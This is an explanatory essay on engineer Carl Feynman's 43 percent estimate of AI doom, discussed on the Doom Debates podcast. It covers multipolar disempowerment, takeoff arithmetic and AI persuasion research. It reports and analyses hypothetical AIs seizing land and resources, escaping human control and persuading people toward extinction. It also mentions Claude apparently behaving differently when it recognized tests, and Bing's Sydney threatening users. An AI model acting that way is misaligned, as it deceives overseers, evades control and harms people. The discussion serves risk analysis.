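# Carl Feynman's case for a high probability of AI doom on Doom Debates

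## The interview and what Feynman's 43 percent means

Carl Feynman is an engineer in the Boston area who has worked on computers, robots and AI for more than four decades. In 2025 he told the podcast Doom Debates that he puts the chance of AI doom at 43 percent. The host, Liron Shapira, recorded the conversation at that year's LessOnline, a conference for the community around the rationality forum LessWrong. The hour-long episode, *Carl Feynman, AI Engineer & Son of Richard Feynman, Says Building AGI* (2025), came out on 4 July, and Shapira posted a transcript on LessWrong the next day.

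People in this debate call such a figure a P(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most high estimates rest on fears about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. AGI, the term in the episode's title, usually means AI that roughly matches people across the board. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its makers intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which it does so. Foom is a very fast takeoff in which one AI improves itself and overpowers everyone else. It would leave a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. Feynman worries more about a multipolar scenario, in which there are many powerful AIs and none of them controls the rest.

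### From MIT to giving up AI work

Feynman grew up around physics as the son of the physicist Richard Feynman. He told Shapira that he turned to philosophy as a rebellious teenager and majored in it at MIT, which left him room to take many electrical engineering electives. He then earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and has since designed chips, built large parallel computers and robots, and worked on several kinds of AI. On his LessWrong profile, he also lists optics and recalls his delight at discovering the Extropians, an early circle of technological optimists, around 1992.

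Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, appeared on one of Feynman's mailing lists in the 1990s. Feynman took him for a graduate student, but he was a teenager. In 2001 Yudkowsky planned to build an AI himself, and Feynman was keen to join until his wife talked him out of it. Both men were enthusiastic about AI at that point. As Feynman tells it, the worry grew gradually as they noticed one thing after another that might go wrong, until there were too many to avoid.

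By about 2003 Feynman considered doom a real possibility, but he kept working in AI for two more decades because he thought the danger was a long way off. A chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 changed his mind. Users soon drew out a persona called Sydney, which threatened some of them and declared its love to a journalist. Feynman thought Sydney "was really trying to do bad things" and that only its incompetence stopped it. He thought a slightly smarter version would be "pretty doomy". So he offered to work on everything except the AI parts of his job at a business data processing firm, and his employers agreed.

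Shapira is a software entrepreneur who found Yudkowsky's writing as a student in 2007 and still agrees with nearly all of it. He started Doom Debates in mid-2024 to make the wider public take extinction from AI seriously, and he volunteers for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. He's not a neutral interviewer, and he and Feynman agree for much of the episode, though their disagreements are more useful.

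### How he got to 43

One reader of the transcript took the oddly exact figure as a good sign, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters who give finer-grained probabilities tend to do better. Feynman evidently wrote the reply under the transcript, since it explains how "I got to 43%". He had started with "a very imprecise 50% based on feels" and moved the number a few points every few weeks, when something in the news made him more or less worried. It was in the 70s for a while and had fallen to 41 by the time of the reply.

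One of these changes came up in the interview. Shapira remembered a higher figure from an earlier conversation, and Feynman said it had dropped three percentage points, which makes the old figure about 46 percent. He said more people were noticing the problem and gave the example of J.D. Vance, the US vice president, who had apparently read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Feynman admitted that Vance hadn't told anyone what he concluded from it.

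The reply describes two later changes to his estimate. Feynman raised it when Claude, Anthropic's AI model, seemed to have stopped misbehaving in tests because it could tell that they were tests. He lowered it when a group of well-known people signed a statement against building superintelligence. He doesn't name the statement, but it is almost certainly the one that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. The text calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures in its newsletter. If that is the right statement, the 41 percent dates from late October 2025 or after. Feynman compared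 the mood to nuclear disarmament in the 1950s, very preliminary but in the right direction.

Going from 46 to 43 percent means treating the news as about 1.13 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. That's a modest claim, even for news about what a vice president reads. The fall from the 70s is much bigger. A drop from 70 to 43 percent cuts the odds of doom to about a third of what they were, and Feynman doesn't explain in his reply what caused it.

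His rule for raising his estimate also has a gap. He raises it each time something that people predicted years ago as part of a doom scenario happens. But he says he predicted the Claude result himself in about 2002. If he was already confident it would happen, his estimate should have included it, and the result should have changed the number very little. By the same logic, he should lower his estimate a little whenever a predicted bad sign fails to appear on schedule. He may do this too, but he only describes raising it.

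Feynman says that "precision does not reflect accuracy", and that he can defend the adjustments better than the starting point. If the starting point came from a feeling, it would be hard to disagree.

The Tetlock finding is sound. Friedman and colleagues (2018), including Tetlock, analyzed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to coarse categories consistently made them less accurate. The researchers could score those forecasts because events settled the questions one after another, but there is no series of extinctions against which to score Feynman's 43 percent.

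Feynman's 43 percent is a rough estimate, and Shapira defends his own number as one too. In a December 2023 interview, which he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he gave 50 percent and said that it could equally be "10 to 90". People accuse him of inventing the 50, he said, but the same people would find 0.01 percent obviously too low, so they must have some range in mind themselves. And anyone who has to make a decision needs a number to work with. Feynman's decisions fit a number near the middle. He gave up AI work, but he still saves for retirement and looks forward to getting another dog.

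### What counts as doom

Two people can also give the same number for different events. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in September 2026, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Feynman counts it as doom if humanity is gone within one generation. His boundary case is a future in which AIs persuade people not to have children and everyone now alive dies of old age. He allowed that some slightly better futures might still count, but he didn't describe any. He would be fine with humanity thriving for several generations before people wire computers into their brains and head into space as "weird cyborgs".

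Shapira tested this with an argument from the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had debated the year before. As Shapira presents it, Hanson sees AIs as our descendants and argues that values have always shifted between generations. For example, many people who would once have called gay marriage wrong now accept it. On this argument, anyone who doesn't want to freeze morality where it stands today has no reason to object if the next shift hands the universe to machines. Feynman said he objects "because I love my wife and I don't want her to die," and he feels the same about his children. He does think a galaxy full of machine civilisations in 10,000 years would be wonderful.

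Feynman's reply doesn't refute Hanson, whose argument is about who should inherit the far future. The reply is about when the handover happens and who dies in it, so a follower of Hanson could accept all of it and ask for a slower handover. Shapira noted that Hanson never asked anyone to die for the sake of these descendants. Hanson thinks the danger is a false alarm. But the reply does explain Feynman's threshold, because he is thinking about particular people, most of whom are alive now.

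Shapira cares about them too, but he also cares about what comes afterwards. The future that depresses him most is grey goo, a universe full of machinery that only copies itself. He said a rich alien culture of AIs would be worse than having his friends and family live, but much better than goo. He doesn't expect such a culture, because a contest for control of the universe would favour whatever cares least about anything except reproducing. Feynman had the same fear, of things with "the powers of gods and the morals of bacteria". They disagree about the rich culture, which Feynman still counts as doom if it replaces us.

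A year later, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira defined doom as humanity permanently losing more than 99 percent of all future value. By that definition, people who live happily forever but never leave one small planet might count as doomed, though Feynman would say they had survived. Shapira then suggested a test he thought might be cleaner, which is whether the future holds less value than the present. By that test, the same people might not count as doomed. With definitions this loose, the seven-point gap between Feynman's 43 percent and Shapira's 50 percent means very little.

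### The other 57 percent

The two men differ more in what they hope for. Feynman admits he doesn't know what happens in his 57 percent: "I just think that somebody smarter than me will do the right thing." That 57 percent includes most futures in which people keep AI aligned up to superintelligence. In his best case, millions of copies of something smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann "fix everything forever". He also allows "a tiny sliver" for AI keeping us around because we're interesting, which Shapira thinks is wishful. In each of these examples somebody builds superintelligence and it turns out well, though Feynman didn't say how much of the 57 percent they cover.

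Shapira assigns half his probability to good outcomes, mostly ones in which nobody builds superintelligence, or not for a long time, because the pause movement works or people get frightened enough to stop. He also leaves some room for the problem being easier than it looks. If superintelligence is built, his chance of a good result falls to "25% or less".

Those two figures imply another that Shapira never states. Let h be the chance that people hold back, and g the chance of a good result if they go ahead and build. If holding back always averts doom, then:

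0.5 = h + (1 − h)g

If g is 0.25, h is 1/3, and if g is zero, h is 1/2. Shapira's numbers therefore imply a chance of between one in three and one in two that humanity will restrain itself, which is a fairly hopeful view of politics for someone who thinks the world is heading for disaster without realizing it.

Feynman offered no such split, and said he didn't have "such an elaborate branching tree of futures". But by the same sum, his chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence is 0.43 divided by (1 − h), where h is the chance of restraint. If he thinks somebody will certainly build it, the figure stays at 43 percent. If he thinks restraint has a one-in-three chance, it rises to about 65 percent, and it exceeds one half if h is above 14 percent. He must think restraint has some chance, since a statement against building superintelligence led him to lower his number.

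The episode's title ends "Likely Means Human EXTINCTION!" Shapira holds that view, putting the probability of doom at 75 percent or more if the AI is built. Feynman's 43 percent is below even odds, and it covers every future, including those in which people stop. Early in the episode, Shapira asked Feynman whether his mainline scenario, the course of events he thinks most likely, was that humanity gets wiped out in the next decade or so. Feynman said "It sure looks like that," but a scenario can be the most likely one and still have a probability below half. He may well hold the stronger view in the title, but he never put a number on it.

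Yudkowsky dislikes the practice of quoting a p(doom), partly for this reason. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces five of his objections, and two fit this interview: the useful number is one that depends on what people do, and people who share a number "may have wildly different models". He would rather ask what minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction. The post also suggests a milder fix, separating the chance of doom if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. One commenter defended the numbers because anyone choosing between safety plans has to estimate how much each would lower the risk. That defence works less well for Feynman's 43 percent, which isn't conditional.

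### Next to the estimates of 2026

In September 2026 these figures reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions learned that AI researchers routinely exchange estimates of the chance of human extinction. The estimates that Axios collected that month range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, 10 to 20. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026)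 only that the chance is "not zero".

Feynman's 43 percent, or 41, is therefore high by the standards of the people who run the AI laboratories, but ordinary on Doom Debates, where Shapira says guests commonly offer 85. Feynman sets no deadline for his estimate. Shapira said 50 percent by 2040 in December 2023, and 50 percent by 2050 in 2026. Since he had also guessed about 60 percent by 2060, his estimate has fallen slightly at most.

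Shapira wouldn't make much of the exact number, because he considers any double-digit estimate sane, including the 12 percent he recalls from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He says 50 percent mainly to show how wrong he thinks a figure like 0.01 percent is, which is roughly what he remembers the policy writer Dean Ball giving him. By that standard, Feynman's 43 percent is the same answer he gave when his estimate was in the 70s.

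## How competing AIs could leave no room for people

The multipolar future that Feynman fears is a form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles. He told Shapira, though, that his version was "maybe not so gradual". In it, AIs with different purposes struggle against each other and use up the space and materials that people depend on. "When the elephants fight, the mice cry," he said. This could happen even if none of the AIs hated people or disobeyed the people who gave it its purpose.

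He never set this out as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. Several developers build superintelligences.
2. These AIs have different goals.
3. Each AI gathers resources, because resources help with almost any goal.
4. The AIs don't cooperate with one another.
5. People need some of the same resources and can't defend them.

If all five are true, people eventually lose what they need to live. To illustrate the first two, Feynman gave the example of Anthropic training Claude 6, DeepMind training Gemini 7 and OpenAI training GPT-15, all with "slightly different desires". The argument is weakest on why the AIs wouldn't cooperate and why people couldn't defend themselves, which he said much less about.

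### From desert land to city apartments

In Feynman's story, AIs start by building factories, solar cells, launch pads and data centres on cheap land, such as Oklahoma prairie or New Mexico desert. As they expand, a growing share of land becomes worth more to them than to its owners, and people move closer together until everyone lives in luxury city apartments. Machines in "the mysterious robot suburbs" supply everything people need, until one day the supplies stop coming.

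Until that last step, nobody has to break a law. The owners sell because the price is good. The danger is that people who have sold all the land, including the farms that cover more than a third of it, depend on somebody else for food. Crowding itself wouldn't kill anyone, since the whole human population would fit into New Mexico at the density of Manhattan.

Shapira asked why the owners couldn't just phone the chief executive and say "I own you. Keep providing the stuff." Feynman replied that by then the chief executive has built a better chief executive, and the firm has gone through a hostile takeover. It ends up under a fourth-generation AI from some distant country that doesn't speak English and doesn't care what its human owners think. He doubted that AIs would keep believing in human ownership through many generations of managers, though he would count it as a good outcome if they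 did. The best precedent he could think of was religion, since people have spent centuries explaining why God is in charge of a world where, in Feynman's view, he doesn't exist.

Turnover among managers isn't enough to make Feynman's case, though. Some companies have replaced every employee several times over and still pay dividends to the heirs of their first shareholders, because courts enforce the shareholders' claims and police enforce the courts' decisions. For Feynman's scenario to happen, those institutions would also have to fail or come under AI control.

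Owners might also lose out without anyone taking their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to landowners before the industrial revolution, when most capital was farmland. Factories and supply chains then created new kinds of capital with much higher returns. A family that kept its fields could stay comfortable while other people came to run the country. The comparison is a good reason to expect human owners to lose influence, but it doesn't explain why they would starve.

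### Jobs or guns

Shapira and Feynman had both read two works from early 2025 that tell a similar story. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70 percent of spending.

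If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. People have less money to spend, so firms pay less attention to what they want. A state that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The losses reinforce each other, because firms that gain from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but decide very little, while in the worse one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI plotting against people.

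Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and the essay predicts that states and companies earning their income from AI will do the same. In their account, firms automate from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior staff and then by laying off layers of managers until only the top executives remain. At a few firms, the board finally replaces the executives with AI too. Drago and Laine call that last step their most speculative, and they think people can still prevent all of this.

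Feynman disagreed with the emphasis on economics. "Power is fundamental," he said, and it "grows from the barrel of a gun". People could be economically useless and still be in control if they were able to destroy the AIs. He thinks people already can't do this, because the AIs are well defended, and he expects their defences to improve.

Evidence from oil states partly supports his view. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, but Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed very poor. Omanis seem to have benefited from that threat even though their rulers didn't need their labour.

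But Feynman's view is closer to the paper's than he made it sound. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss force, pointing out that rulers have always needed soldiers and police who could refuse an order, and have always had to fear an uprising. Automated security forces would remove the risk of refusal and could make an uprising futile. The difference between the two views matters most when choosing a remedy. Sharing the profits from AI might solve much of the problem if its root is lost wages, but if Feynman is right, a guaranteed income lasts only as long as people can force someone to pay it.

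### Seventeen firms and the oxygen

Shapira also raised the objection that competition might protect people, since rival firms keep each other in check today and customers mostly benefit. Feynman replied that it makes no difference to us "if one firm or 17 firms decides to use all the oxygen". He thought 17 firms were more likely to do it, because each would be trying to get a little more than it had.

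This is the tragedy of the commons. A single firm in charge of the whole atmosphere could weigh the harm to people against its own gain and stop in time. When there are 17, a firm that holds back mostly leaves more for the other 16. But the number only matters if the firms care at least slightly whether people can breathe. If they don't care at all, one firm has no more reason to stop than 17 do. (Oxygen probably wouldn't run out first in any case. At the rate we burn fossil fuels today, using it all up would take tens of thousands of years.)

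The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had told a fuller version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, companies automate their management to keep up with their rivals, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure that the companies are not serving humanity, they are too well defended to stop, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

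Markets protect people who have something to trade, courts protect people who can sue, and people who can do neither may still be able to fight. Feynman's reply works only if people can no longer trade, sue, or fight.

Yudkowsky explains in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) why trade wouldn't save us, even though it looks the safest of these. It looks safe because of the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. But the law assumes that both sides go on existing, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone's work will earn enough to keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay.

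Still, people have more to sell than their work. In Feynman's story, they own the land at the start, and the AIs pay them for it. They could buy food with that money for a long time, if somebody enforces their contracts. In Critch's story, the law fails because the companies sell so many cheap goods that nobody can prove the companies do harm, and governments can't shut them down without a civil war. So the reply about the 17 firms is convincing for the end of the story, when people have lost everything else, but much less so for the beginning.

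### Would the AIs make a deal?

Feynman doesn't explain why superintelligences would fight over resources instead of dividing them up. Fighting is wasteful, and minds that much smarter than ours should be good at avoiding it. A deal might be difficult because an AI that stops to negotiate may fall behind one that doesn't, and because it may be hard to trust a promise from something that can rewrite itself or build a successor. But Feynman's argument requires that no deal holds, and these difficulties don't establish that.

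A deal among the AIs might not include people. In 1885 the European powers agreed in Berlin on rules for dividing up Africa, and no Africans took part in the negotiations. Superintelligences could also settle their differences peacefully and leave us with nothing. Feynman could therefore drop the premise that the AIs don't cooperate, as long as none of the AIs with any bargaining power cares about people.

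If even one of the AIs does care about people, that might be enough, because we need little. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone. Growing food conventionally takes a few hundred times more energy, but still well under one percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with a tenth of the world's resources could easily trade some of them to the others in return for leaving us alone.

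Without a deal, an AI that wanted us to survive would have to defend our land and food against its rivals while they put all their resources into growth. Feynman said that if all the AIs wanted us to survive, "maybe we wouldn't get squashed", and that a "nice singleton" would be very nice. He didn't consider the case where a few AIs cared and the rest didn't, which seems at least as likely as either extreme.

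### A black planet at 300 degrees

Shapira brought up Yudkowsky's idea that AIs would run the Earth as hot as they could while it could still shed its heat. Feynman agreed, and added that they would paint everything black and pump the atmosphere "into big cans", because the planet would radiate heat better without it. Shapira asked whether he saw at least a 30 percent chance that they'd be having this conversation on an Earth like that in a couple of decades, and Feynman replied that they wouldn't be having the conversation.

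Factories and computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and a planet can lose large amounts of heat only by radiating it into space. For a perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T, the power radiated per square metre is:

P = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴

Feynman's figure was 300 degrees Celsius, or 573 kelvin. A black surface at that temperature radiates about 6,100 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it would radiate about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, roughly 18 times the sunlight that reaches it. With sunlight alone, a black Earth without air would average only about 5 degrees Celsius. That's why Feynman said the AIs would need fusion reactors instead of solar panels, and "a lot of them". The reactors would have to produce around 150,000 times as much power as humanity uses now.

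So the physics is sound, but it only shows what AIs could do with the planet. Whether they would do it depends partly on what other resources they have. Feynman expects them to be building a Dyson sphere by then, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. Even the full power output of his hot Earth is less than a hundred-millionth of the Sun's. Once AIs have the Sun's energy, they would therefore give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, though they would give up nearly everything if they were still confined to it.

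Yudkowsky answers that an AI that doesn't care about people wouldn't give up even a tiny amount for them. He compares asking it for the Earth's share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Feynman thinks the sphere would kill us anyway, by blocking the sunlight if it's inside the Earth's orbit or by overheating us if it's outside. A shell just beyond the Earth's orbit would be at about 120 degrees Celsius, but one as far out as Saturn would warm the Earth by only a few degrees.

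### Persuasion instead of force

Feynman later added that superintelligences would be extremely good at persuasion, so they might not have to take anything by force. An AI that "wanted to be moral and still get rid of these pesky humans" could talk people out of having children. It might even talk them into killing themselves, though he wasn't sure that was possible.

Feynman had read a book in which AI persuades people that humanity is a cancer on the planet. They agree to die out over two or three years and leave the AIs to look after nature. He found this "chillingly plausible". He also mentioned "being entertained to death", which Shapira took to mean entertainment so good that people stop bothering with each other and have no children.

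Shapira usually imagines a much more sudden scenario, in which an AI in somebody's lab breaks into badly defended data centres. He wakes up to find the internet down, though his router is fine. Later that day the power goes off, and nobody ever fixes it. Feynman thought the AIs were more likely to use persuasion, because they wouldn't cut the power if it was easier to convince everybody to die.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that persuasion could do more damage than it has in the past. An ideology that destroys its followers normally dies with them, which limits the harm it can do, but that limit disappears if AIs can spread the ideology without human followers.

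There is now good evidence that AI persuades people better than other people do, at least in text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI models shifted views on immigration by 0.203 points on its scale, while humans shifted them by 0.135. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom they let choose the issues and paid to prepare. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In another of their experiments, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

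The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. Nobody will slow the AI down outside a laboratory, so this result doesn't make it less dangerous, but its arguments fall short of the irresistible ones Feynman has in mind. Even at full speed, it persuaded only 48 percent of the people who had started out opposed.

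Getting people to act is a separate problem. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short chat with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effect was mostly on people who already supported the cause, and most people don't start out sympathetic to human extinction. The approach that worked best on opinions was also the worst at getting signatures. Participants were paid to take part, and signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than giving up on having children.

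Persuasion would also have to work on nearly everyone. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the last, and it would take 13 generations, or nearly 400 years, to get from eight billion people to one million. Feynman's threshold for doom is one generation. If one percent of people ignored the AIs and went on having families, there would still be 80 million of them. Persuasion wouldn't be enough to eliminate that group, which again raises the question of whether AIs would use force.

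### Would people put up with it?

People in Feynman's story sell their land, move into apartments and wait for deliveries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects to this kind of passivity in other gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, but doesn't discuss Feynman. It argues that these scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out the conflicts that new technology usually provokes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to produce similar movements, perhaps with better organisers, since many of the people it displaces will be skilled professionals.

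The objection most directly challenges Feynman's premise that people can't defend the resources they need. It also challenges his assumption that several developers will build superintelligence. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the mere expectation of superintelligence provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop AI development.

History doesn't show that such a reaction would succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he doesn't rule out attempts by AI to take over. The machine-breakers also faced human soldiers, who could in principle have changed sides. People who waited until the deliveries stopped would have no farms of their own to fall back on, and they would face the well-defended AIs Feynman describes. Resistance has a much better chance while AI companies still need human staff, customers and permission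 to build.

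## How fast it could happen and when it would be too late

How long people would have to react depends on how soon AI becomes superintelligent and how long it then takes to displace everyone. Feynman thought superintelligence might come very soon, but he expects the displacement to take about ten years. Shapira thinks it could take much less time.

### The forecast for 2026

In a comment he posted on 24 December 2024, Feynman gave a 20 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive between January and August 2026. His model starts with AI taking a year to become twice as capable. If an AI that is twice as capable also does AI research twice as fast, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. The times add up to a finite total:

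1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

The series therefore ends two years after the one-year doubling began. For the series to end in Feynman's window, that doubling must have begun between January and August 2024, some months before he wrote.

The series can't run to its end, because the tenth doubling would have to take about 17 hours and training a leading model takes weeks or months. But reaching superintelligence may take fewer than ten doublings. The first four would make AI 16 times as capable in less than 23 months.

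Feynman acknowledged that governments might step in, that a smarter AI might not be proportionally faster, and that the series leaves out the supply of chips. The date depends most on whether speed increases in proportion to intelligence. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the total is 1/(1 − r) years, which is two years when r is 0.5 and ten years when r is 0.9. When r is 1, progress never speeds up and there is no end date.

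The window has now passed without superintelligence. This is only weak evidence against Feynman's forecast, because he had given an 80 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive then. Someone who had given it a 1 percent chance of arriving would have assigned 99 percent to the actual outcome, only about 1.24 times Feynman's figure.

Feynman seems to have expected AI doom soon. He pays a yearly fee to have his brain frozen if he dies. When he signed up, about ten years before the interview, he thought he was heading for the 22nd century. By the time of the interview, he thought he needed the arrangement only "for another few years".

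### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies have begun to measure the feedback that Feynman's model depends on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

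The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development. These gaps in ability slow the feedback. If agents did 46 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would still take more than half as long as before.

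Another measurement fits Feynman's series rather well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI. In Feynman's model, the pace of progress doubles whenever capability does, so this could be his one-year doubling, starting more than a year late. If so, the pace should double again by about May 2027. If the pace is instead growing at a steady exponential rate, it should double again in November 2027, so it's too early to tell which pattern is right.

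Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI is especially good at well-defined problems with answers that can be checked. This skill is more useful to AI companies, which mostly want to know whether a new method makes training work better, than to mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true.

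Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI with a fixed supply of chips could improve itself very far before progress stalls. In terms of Feynman's series, r might not stay below 1 for long.

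Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, assigns about the same probability to the next two years as Feynman did to eight months of 2026. Feynman's forecast was early, but it no longer looks eccentric.

### Ten years or a few days

Shapira asked whether the takeover in Feynman's mainline scenario would be over in less than a year. "No, it takes 10 years or so," Feynman said. Shapira took this to mean ten years from the interview, and the transcript has Feynman replying, "Not 10 years from the beginning of super intelligence." The reply makes sense if he paused after the first word, meaning that the ten years start when superintelligence arrives. This timeline is hard to reconcile with the start of the episode, where he agreed that humanity looked likely to be wiped out in the next decade or so. Both can be true only if superintelligence was about to arrive, or if "or so" adds quite a few years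 to the decade.

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is foom, which has no ten-year struggle in it. As Feynman describes it, everybody dies "at the same moment".

Shapira asked whether nanotechnology would change the timescale. Feynman thinks it's feasible to build machines the size of bacteria that do a lot of work very quickly, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler developed in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Some bacteria double in number every 20 minutes, so fast copying at that scale is possible. Machines that could copy themselves from common materials wouldn't need mines or supply chains. But nobody has built them, and a superintelligence might still need a long series of experiments to get them working, because thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions.

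Feynman conceded almost at once that the AIs might fight "on a timescale of days instead of years". He had been enthusiastic about nanotechnology in the 1990s, but he seems to have left it out of his ten-year estimate. "You're not as smart as they are and you forget stuff," he explained. The ten-year estimate therefore assumes that AIs have to use more or less ordinary machines. If he includes nanotechnology, his range runs from days to a decade, which is too wide to plan around.

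### A thousand people in one head

Both men assume that abilities far above human level are possible. Shapira calls this his number one intuition about the problem and compares people to plants, which can do a good deal but have no chance against animals. Feynman thinks AI could be very disruptive even with only human-level intelligence, because it could be faster, more numerous and easier to copy than people.

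To picture this, Feynman imagines a thousand little people living inside one person's head and thinking a hundred times faster than normal. Diplomats and comedy writers draft everything the person says, and engineers work out the details of every invention. If the person paused for ten seconds before answering a question, the staff would do almost 280 hours of work, or about seven working weeks. Feynman says we would face many such people, all able to reproduce quickly.

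A thousand ordinary thinkers might still miss something that one extraordinary thinker would see. But there is now direct evidence that the best humans were well short of what is possible in at least one field. Patel points out that an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Faster thinking doesn't speed up factories in the same way, because steel takes the same time to cool however quickly the engineers think.

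### The shed that builds another shed

Feynman had already estimated how fast machines could multiply using ordinary metalworking. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) describes the Autofac, a metal shed one metre on each side, full of robot arms and small machine tools. An AI runs it, mostly from a distant data centre. The shed takes in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and builds a copy of itself in about a month.

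He starts from the time a machinist would need to build all the equipment in a machine shop. He worked this out from what the machines cost, treating everything except the steel as labour, and got about a year. A professional machinist he asked agreed. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the normal size, so at the same cutting speed they finish a part in a fifth of the time. It works around the clock, which he counts as four times as fast, but he doubles the result because a robot is clumsier than a person:

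1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

That allows ten doublings a year. One machine becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) after a year and about a billion (2³⁰) after three. Feynman would put them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they'd build their own windmills and steel mills. He reckons a billion of them would amount to about a third of the world's industrial capacity.

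Steel makes up 92 percent of the machine's inputs by weight, but one reader objected that weight is a poor measure, because most of the effort in a modern economy goes into things like electronics. Feynman agreed that these parts are worth far more per kilogram, and he would import them in a one-kilogram "starter pack" for each machine. That works for the first thousand machines, but the last doubling would need half a billion packs in five weeks, about four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones.

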